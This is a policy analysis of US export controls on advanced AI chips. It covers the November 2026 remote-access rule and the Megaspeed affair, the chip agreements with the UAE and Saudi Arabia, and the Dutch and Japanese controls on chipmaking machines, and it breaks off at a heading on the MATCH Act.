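A company that rents out chips lawfully can also be suspected of diverting them. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

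On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms in the region on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice contains no finding that diversion had taken place. The American and Singaporean investigations continue, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

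Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after press reports about his ties to Megaspeed. The board voted unanimously to bring him back on 23 November, less than two weeks later, and said input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national-security risk, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese government called the claims of spying in the Megaspeed affair "groundless", according to *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026).

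At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 chips. That is more than half of ChinaTalk's central estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents for all the smuggled computing power in China. But the allegation is a poor measure of diversion, because some of the chips may have stayed in South-East Asia and served Chinese customers remotely, which was lawful at the time.

There is some evidence that chips are missing. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. The raid did not establish where the chips went. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of smuggled computing differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, which is several times Megaspeed's entire alleged trade.

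### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

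The authorship may reflect a dispute inside the government. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department then reportedly delayed the blacklisting for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it.

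The rule's main requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who will use the computing.

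A customer's nationality is that of its ultimate parent, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese, as it already did for chip purchases. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a unified whole. Without that provision, an operator could have split one large cluster among several buildings and stayed under the limit in each.

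BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the models that choose what online shops and social media show their users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police because recommendation models run on the same chips as chatbots. An operator would have to know both who its customer was and what the customer was computing.

Under the rule's other main requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption does not apply to the worldwide requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a licence if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

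| Data centre receiving new chips | Computing for Chinese companies | Licence required? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | below the threshold | no, but the exporter must report |
| American company in Malaysia | above the threshold | yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | none | yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | below the threshold | no |
| Japanese company in Japan | above the threshold | yes |

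The Commerce Department can add countries to the list of five. BIS warned that it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status for their countries in the US export system. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

The 90-day period for existing services ends on 17 February 2027. The public can comment until 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to change the rule before the period ends. Operators therefore have to prepare their applications without knowing whether the threshold will change. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and how it adds up linked sites.

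### How small the threshold is

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so the threshold in H100s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758,$$

or about 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. It takes only 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s to reach the same figure. xAI had about 300 times as many chips as the H100 version of the threshold by the middle of 2025.

A cluster of this size is of little use for training a frontier model. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 can perform about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training might achieve 40% of that in practice. On those assumptions, 758 of them would need

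$$\frac{10^{26}}{758 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

which is more than ten years.

BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which helps explain why the threshold is low. The threshold still allows a fair amount of inference. If a copy of Kimi K3 takes two eight-chip H200 servers, a Chinese company could run 47 copies without its data centre needing a licence. That capacity is small by the standards of Alibaba or Tencent, but far more than most known military and criminal uses of AI have required.

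The threshold applies to the computing that Chinese companies receive, not to the size of the data centre, so an operator with 50,000 chips could apparently rent a few hundred to a Chinese company without a licence. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist who studies Asia, argued in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the low threshold covers almost any AI data centre, which is true of those that depend on Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

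The biggest Chinese customers are so far above the threshold that its exact level hardly matters to them. SemiAnalysis names ByteDance as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. Their biggest joint cluster, in South-East Asia, was on course for perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1,250 times the threshold. BIS could raise the threshold tenfold, sparing many smaller operators the paperwork, and still cover nearly all the computing that matters for frontier training.

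### How the five governments responded

On 16 November a government spokesperson defended Singapore as a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law, and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. The government said it was discussing the details with American officials and working with affected companies, but it did not threaten any response.

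Thailand was even more accommodating. Kirida Bhaopichitr, a vice-minister for commerce, told CNBC that the government was prepared for the rule and did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. She promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment, Ang reported.

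Malaysia had already acted against diversion. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The permit applies to chips that leave Malaysia, so it did not restrict Chinese companies that rented computing there. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS filed its rule, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether legally.

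Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that the country had concerns about the American restrictions on chips for overseas data centres. He said he had put Malaysia's position to President Trump at a recent meeting in Manila, but that the country also had to consider the role of American investors such as Nvidia and Google, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Google has a $15 billion project in Malaysia.

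The agreement in that headline is about chips that American companies make in Malaysia. Anwar said Malaysia was prepared to accept an American condition that these chips go only to the United States. He would not accept a similar condition for companies from China or elsewhere, which he said must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The November rule is about advanced AI chips that enter Malaysia and who uses them there. It does not require American factories in Malaysia to sell only to the United States, and accepting that condition would not exempt a Malaysian data centre from the new licences.

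Anwar described the condition as part of continuing negotiations, and its scope is unclear. American chipmakers' plants in Malaysia supply customers around the world, so a literal ban on exports to any other country would be far more drastic than anything in the rule.

Brazil's government had apparently made no public statement on the rule by early December. There is less public evidence for including Brazil than for including the other countries, since none of the seven companies on the November blacklist is there. Chinese investment may be why the rule covers Brazil. In December 2025 TikTok, which ByteDance owns outside the United States, announced plans to invest more than 200 billion reais (nearly $40 billion) in a data centre in the state of Ceará. TikTok's video recommendations would probably qualify for the exemption from the remote-access requirement. But a data centre in Brazil needs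 a licence for its chips whatever it computes, unless the company receiving them is American.

None of the four governments that responded rejected the rule outright. But they depend on the United States for the chips, and BIS had just listed the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, so their restraint is weak evidence that they consider the rule fair. China has reacted more sharply and threatened countermeasures.

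### Early effects on customers and operators

Tencent predicted that a shortage of computing would slow training, and Alibaba predicted that it would slow cloud growth. The shortage has mostly not begun, because existing services have until February to get licences.

Supplies to the region have already tightened. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. Such a pause can affect even buyers with no Chinese customers. It may be brief if Nvidia only needs time to work out which orders require a licence, but it could last longer if BIS receives several thousand applications at once, or if Nvidia has become unusually cautious since the Megaspeed affair.

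Data-centre operators have been reluctant to predict much. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, stressed on the day after BIS filed the rule that it was "still an interim rule". Her company is better placed than many of its competitors because it has an American parent and is therefore exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries.

Garcia Herrero expects the financiers of the region's data centres to be among the main losers, along with Chinese AI companies. Large American cloud companies pay for much of their construction from cash flow, and also issue bonds and borrow privately. Developers in South-East Asia depend more on leasing to tenants, and Chinese firms dominate that market. A developer that borrowed against a long lease still has to repay the loan if its tenant can no longer use the chips. The building, power supply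 and cooling keep their value only if another customer wants that much computing in the same place.

Other customers may well appear, since the whole industry is short of computing power. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that American and Chinese technology companies have both pledged to invest billions of dollars in the region. The rule gives the American companies an advantage in taking over capacity that Chinese tenants leave, because they can bring in new chips without a country licence. Investors also have to allow for further changes, since Wen reports that members of Congress were trying to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

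### What the rule gains and what it costs

Rhodium Group compared two possible American policies. In its strict scenario, the United States firmly enforces the limits on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. American computing capacity in 2027 would then be 12 times what Chinese companies can use, instead of 6. By 2030 it would be 17 times as large if China's chip production grows slowly and 5 times as large if it grows quickly.

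The remote-access rule could account for only part of that difference. Suppose it removed all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents from IFP's forecast for 2027 and Chinese companies replaced none of them. Their total would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million, which would raise the American advantage by a factor of about 1.47. Applied to Rhodium's figures, this would turn a ratio of 6 into nearly 9. With the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of China's lag, where effective computing at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, the extra delay would be

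$$\frac{\ln 1.47}{\ln 12} \approx 0.16 \text{ years},$$

or about two months. With fourfold growth it would be a little over three.

This calculation treats all computing power as interchangeable, which may understate the effect on the leading developers. Foreign data centres can offer large clusters of Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy. Losing one such cluster could delay a training run by much more than the national average suggests. However, IFP attributes part of China's success in keeping up to distillation (training on the output of American models), which a limit on renting chips does not prevent.

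Chinese companies could also replace some of the computing power they lose. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are equivalent to more than half of what these companies currently rent abroad. If they ran seriously short of computing power for training, Beijing would have a reason to let more of those chips in. Washington would then have closed one source of American chips while Chinese developers got a similar number from another it had already approved.

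Renting computing power in a different country will not help Chinese customers much, because the remote-access requirement applies everywhere abroad. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka. A rule for the five countries alone would not have covered that arrangement and would have encouraged others to copy it.

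The requirement may not cover data centres in the United States, because it applies only when a chip is exported or transferred abroad. Chinese companies could apparently still rent computing there, unless another restriction applies. This would keep the chips within easy reach of American law enforcement but do little to limit China's total computing power.

Rhodium's other scenario has a similar weakness. In it, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent computing through large American cloud companies. The United States would keep the revenue and could cut off access in a crisis. But the American advantage would fall from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to 5 or even 3 times by 2030, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows. Rhodium considers a muddled course between the two scenarios most likely, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

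The five-country requirement is harder to justify as a limit on renting, because the worldwide rule already covers renting. Its purpose is to stop physical diversion, and a licence lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave. But the requirement applies equally to a suspicious trading company and to a university in São Paulo. A local cloud company must wait for a licence even if it has never had a Chinese customer, while an American competitor in the same town does not. BIS could defend the exemption by arguing that it can investigate and punish American companies more easily. The exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

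Non-Chinese investors who want to avoid licences have a reason to build in countries outside the list. Some of this investment would go to places with a lower risk of diversion, which is presumably what BIS wants. But smugglers would have the same reason to move, and BIS would then have to add more countries. Governments that attract the displaced business might wonder whether their own countries will be added to the list.

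The rule also does not limit the use of Chinese models by others. A Malaysian company can run an open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek on licensed Nvidia chips and sell the service to anyone outside the restricted countries. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. This is a problem if the goal is for the world to use American AI, but much less of one if the goal is to slow the training of China's next models.

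The rule's security gain will depend mostly on BIS's licensing decisions. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could approve nearly every existing contract or almost none. If it approves the largest clusters for Chinese developers, the rule will mainly give the US government better information about who uses American chips, while placing a considerable burden on smaller operators. If it refuses them, the period after 17 February will provide the first real test of Tencent's prediction of slower training.

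## The Gulf states and access to chips by agreement

In July 2026, four months before it tightened the rules for South-East Asia, BIS let a short list of buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import advanced AI chips without a licence or a limit on numbers. The UAE had worked towards this for more than two years. It promised investment in the United States and supported the American war against Iran, and its main AI company removed Chinese equipment. Saudi Arabia has also promised large investments, but its companies still need licences.

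### From single licences to agreements

In 2023 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to both countries because they were on a US list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The first broader deal came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, and took a seat on its board. G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit G42's use of the technology, and that Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal. CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers this deal the inspiration for the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have kept both Gulf states in the middle tier.

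The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, while the president was visiting the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi the two governments announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) data-centre campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

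The agreement did not replace export licences, which the United States was slow to grant. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chips, for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The day before, the United States and Saudi Arabia had signed their own AI partnership. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis by three researchers critical of the deals, attributes the delay to concerns across the US bureaucracy. The Commerce Department reportedly delayed approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

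The July 2026 rule removed most of that friction for the UAE. BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies, and let listed buyers obtain chips without a licence. BIS estimated in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that the whole change, which also covers satellites and military goods, would save about 50 licence applications a year. The main benefit to the UAE was therefore certainty that officials in Washington would not delay an order for months, rather than less paperwork.

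### What the two countries have received

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips promised or sought | 500,000 a year (reported) | 600,000 over three years (Humain's plan) |
| Chips licensed, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s for G42 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Limit since July 2026 | none for listed buyers | licences still required |
| First known delivery | May 2026, number undisclosed | December 2025, number undisclosed |
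| Data centres planned | 5 GW campus | more than 6 GW |
| Latest progress | buildings for 200 megawatts (MW) finished | 84 MW programme due to start in late 2026 |
| Investment pledged in the US | $1.4 trillion | almost $1 trillion |

If each GB300 counts as one B300 processor, G42's 35,000 chips come to about 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a middle-tier country. It is still far less than the Gulf companies wanted. Humain's licence, for example, covered about 6% of the chips in its plan.

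Power and buildings now limit the UAE more than licences do. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100 MW data centre. At that ratio, 500,000 chips would need about 1,400 MW, seven times the capacity of the campus's first two buildings. Those buildings were finished but only entering commissioning on 8 December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE Embassy in Washington had said the campus would bring 500 MW online in 2026, which now looks out of reach. The original target for that year was 200 MW, according to Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*.

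The full 5 GW campus is much less certain. It could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites because of Iranian threats.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a deployment of about 27,000 processors and up to 84 MW, with larger ones to follow from mid-2027 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 MW (The National, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*). Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah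 (2026). One gigawatt of capacity filled with chips costs tens of billions of dollars, so 6 GW is more an ambition than a construction plan.

The investment pledges are the hardest to check because there is no agreed way to separate new money from investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway. The UAE's trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge. The data centre commitment is more specific. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that the UAE reaffirmed this commitment.

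### Which conditions are public

The full text of the July 2026 rule is public. Chips can go to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list consists of Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its cloud company Core42; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Approval of the agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) puts this limit in its title, but much of the commentary missed it. BIS also committed to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

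The security conditions are mostly secret, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The Commerce Department made the 2025 licences subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, but the department has not published them. G42 runs the chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which has physical and cybersecurity protocols, according to UAE Preferred's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). Free Press Journal's *America Opens The Gate For Advanced Chips To G42* reports that the Commerce Department approved this framework.

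In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Two months later the State Department wrote that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It is unclear whether the system works yet.

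Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promoted the data centres in May 2025 by saying that American companies would run them. The reported split of the chips, with four-fifths going to buyers other than G42, is consistent with that. But the July rule doesn't require American companies to run the data centres, and G42 can now buy as many chips as it likes for its own use.

Just Security wrote in August that the old licences had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres, and that these restrictions lapsed when G42 no longer needed licences. The November 2026 rule seems to have restored much of what was lost, since its limit on renting to Chinese companies applies worldwide. G42 is probably covered, because BIS said in July that approved buyers remained subject to end-use rules. Renting below the rule's threshold would now be lawful unless an unpublished condition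 forbids it.

The most far-reaching condition is partly public. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether G42 could comply by registering a new parent company in Delaware or would have to give up control, a far larger concession. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

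### The case for the agreements

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute (MEI) in Washington, argues that because the United States competes with China on total computing power, it should add capacity wherever partners have energy and money. While chips are scarce, Gulf data centres add to the total only if they have power ready sooner than American ones. According to Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data centre before the war took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. A six-month wartime delay would more than erase that advantage of about two months.

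The agreements also bring in revenue for American technology firms, a benefit that *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) mentions. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, 500,000 chips a year would cost $20 billion, only about 4% of Nvidia's annual sales at their autumn 2026 rate.

A third argument is that Gulf states denied American chips will turn to China. The American Security Project, another Washington think tank, argues that broad controls had already ceded influence over the region's AI to China, and that Chinese systems there could be used for surveillance. In the short run, China has few chips to offer the Gulf, because its chipmakers cannot meet demand even at home. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concludes from this shortage that the United States can ask for a lot in return for its chips, since no other country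 can supply them at scale.

I find this the most persuasive argument for bargaining with the Gulf states, and there is evidence for it. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and agreed to American monitoring because it wanted the chips, and a flat refusal would have achieved neither. But the argument supports giving access in stages much more than it supports a rule that lifts the limit on the number of chips all at once.

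### The case against

Critics worry first about China. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China had then used it to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had since cut its Chinese ties. No public evidence shows that anyone has diverted chips supplied under the agreement, but this means little so far because G42's first batch arrived only in May 2026. Smuggling thousands of chips out of a guarded campus would be hard, but a Chinese customer could use them through an intermediary, which would be much harder to notice.

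In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned that the United States was about to swap its dependence on the region's oil for dependence on its data centres. The war has since shown the physical risk, with Iranian drones and missiles hitting data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in August. That month, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Leber calculated in Just Security that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

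Their other concern is frontier computing under a foreign government. If filled with GB300s at the ratio above, the campus's first 200 MW would hold about 70,000, equivalent to some 265,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep clusters of this size in a few trusted countries. The UAE may well be trustworthy enough to host them, but its government could also use them as leverage over American companies that come to rely on them. According to the State Department's summary, quoted in The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026), the government has said openly that it wants to align with American technology "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making".

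Democrats in Congress also allege a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. A company linked to him bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before the president took office. MGX then used the venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee described these dealings in a report, and Senator Warren called for Lutnick to testify. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had bought access, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But the payments make it harder to trust the official security reasoning, especially while the conditions are secret.

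### What other governments now expect

An article in Just Security predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for the same status as the UAE. The UAE had itself lobbied by pointing to the precedent of India, which had been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*.

Two American initiatives encourage such hopes. The first is a programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025 to promote exports of complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government can support these packages with finance and diplomacy. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats the Gulf deals as part of the same effort to spread American AI abroad. But the order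 left the export controls in force, so a country may still have to wait for a licence before it receives the chips in a promoted package.

The second is Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The UAE joined in January 2026. Helberg told Reuters, in a report carried by Zawya, that the UAE could contribute logistics, industrial capacity, capital and energy. He has also suggested that G42's monitoring system might spread across the group.

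Membership in Pax Silica doesn't guarantee access to chips, however. Singapore was among the first to sign the declaration, but the November 2026 rule still singled it out. Singapore and the UAE are both trading hubs with a risk of diversion, yet Washington tightened the rules for Singapore within months of loosening them for the UAE, which had offered matching data centres, monitoring and help in a war. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a separate deal with the White House is worth more than a good record or membership in a group.

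### Licences as bargaining tools

A negotiated licence can still serve security if the buyer's concessions reduce a risk that export controls are meant to prevent. Removing Huawei equipment and letting American officials see who uses a cluster both do this. Investing $1.4 trillion in the United States does not make chips in Abu Dhabi harder to misuse. Support in a war is some evidence of loyalty but gives little information about G42's customers.

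American ownership of G42 would help enforcement by putting the parent company within reach of US courts and investigators. It would also give American investors a large share of a valuable Emirati business, so the US government would have an obvious reason to call it a security measure.

The method also requires Washington to be willing to refuse exports. That was easy when G42 was waiting for its first 35,000 chips, but it will be much harder once OpenAI, Microsoft and others have large clusters in the UAE, because a dispute with the Emirati government would also put their computing at risk. The rule's deadline keeps some pressure on G42, but through ownership rather than any published standard of conduct.

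Soliman, who supports the agreements, wants the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements, and the MEI memo presents this as a way to show other buyers what they need to do. Publication would also let critics check whether G42 meets the requirements. If BIS renews G42's approval in April 2027 after an inspection whose results it is willing to describe, the licence will still be working as a security control. If BIS renews it without comment after G42 sells some shares or announces another round of investment, the licence will look much more like something granted in return for those deals.

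## Chip factories and machines in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The United States could bargain with the Gulf states because they wanted chips designed by American firms. It has less power over chip factories and chipmaking machines, many of which are owned or made by companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. To hold back Chinese chipmaking, it has had to persuade those governments to adopt similar rules or claim authority over their companies' goods. In December 2026 Congress was preparing to vote on the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American rules before imposing those rules on their companies.

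### What each country supplies

Chip factories build dozens of patterned layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines to print the patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

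The smallest feature a machine can print in one pass is roughly

$$d = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and $k$ is about 0.28 in good factory conditions. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an $NA$ of 1.35, which gives 40 nanometres. An ordinary EUV machine (13.5 and 0.33) gets to about 11. China has never received an EUV machine from ASML and still relies on repeated passes with immersion machines, so the argument since 2023 has mostly been about the older type.

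Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and competes directly with the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials. Japanese companies have an estimated 48% of the market for chipmaking materials, according to Fortune (2024). One such material is dichlorosilane, a gas that factories use to lay down thin films. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that Japan leads in the ultrapure grade.

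The main South Korean suppliers are the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and Taiwan's is TSMC.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML assembles the NXT:1980i, an immersion machine, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. A machine sold to a Chinese factory never enters the United States, but the United States has claimed authority over such sales in two ways.

In October 2023, BIS extended US export law to the machine on the basis of its American parts. Foreign goods bound for China normally fall under that law only if American content makes up more than 25% of their value. BIS cut the threshold to zero for this class of machine when it was going to an advanced Chinese factory, so a single American part was enough. The machine's light source comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego.

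In December 2024 BIS added a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines, which works in steps:

1. The machine must be of a listed type, and advanced immersion machines are.
2. It must be made with American technology or software, or contain something that is, such as a computer chip. A lithography machine is full of chips, and practically every chip factory uses some American equipment, so almost any modern machine qualifies.
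3. It must be going to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, such as China.
4. It must not come from an exempt country. BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty others, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

A Dutch machine therefore meets every condition except the last. The US government claims the legal power to block the sale but has so far chosen not to use it, mostly because the Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls.

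### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement on export controls in early 2023 but did not publish its terms. That March, the Dutch cabinet wrote to the lower house of parliament that national and international security required wider export controls on chipmaking machines. It said it would propose these controls internationally and introduce national ones in the meantime.

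From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. The rule covered machines that can line up one layer on another to within 1.5 nanometres, a measure called overlay. The NXT:1980i, at about 1.6, fell just outside the limit. A month later the American zero-content rule covered it, and ASML had to apply to Washington for a licence. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to the 1980i and its predecessor, which moved the decision from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

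Japan's controls began in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. The list included wafer-cleaning tools, testers for EUV masks (the templates that carry the pattern) and all immersion lithography machines, according to Taipei Times (2023). In early 2025 the government proposed adding 21 more items, some for quantum computing. Market Access Map counts this as the third expansion in under two years.

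Both countries' rules are looser than the American ones, above all on servicing. American companies may not repair or maintain machines in China's advanced factories. By Fortune (2024)'s account, Washington spent much of that year trying to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from doing so. China threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it agreed, and Toyota privately warned officials in Tokyo that Beijing might cut off minerals that carmakers need, as Verdict reported. In 2026 both countries still let their companies service machines that they could no longer sell, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

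The American rules also bar sales to particular Chinese factories and companies, whereas Dutch officials decide each application separately. The Dutch approach could in principle be just as strict, but the licences are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often officials refuse applications.

### The MATCH Act

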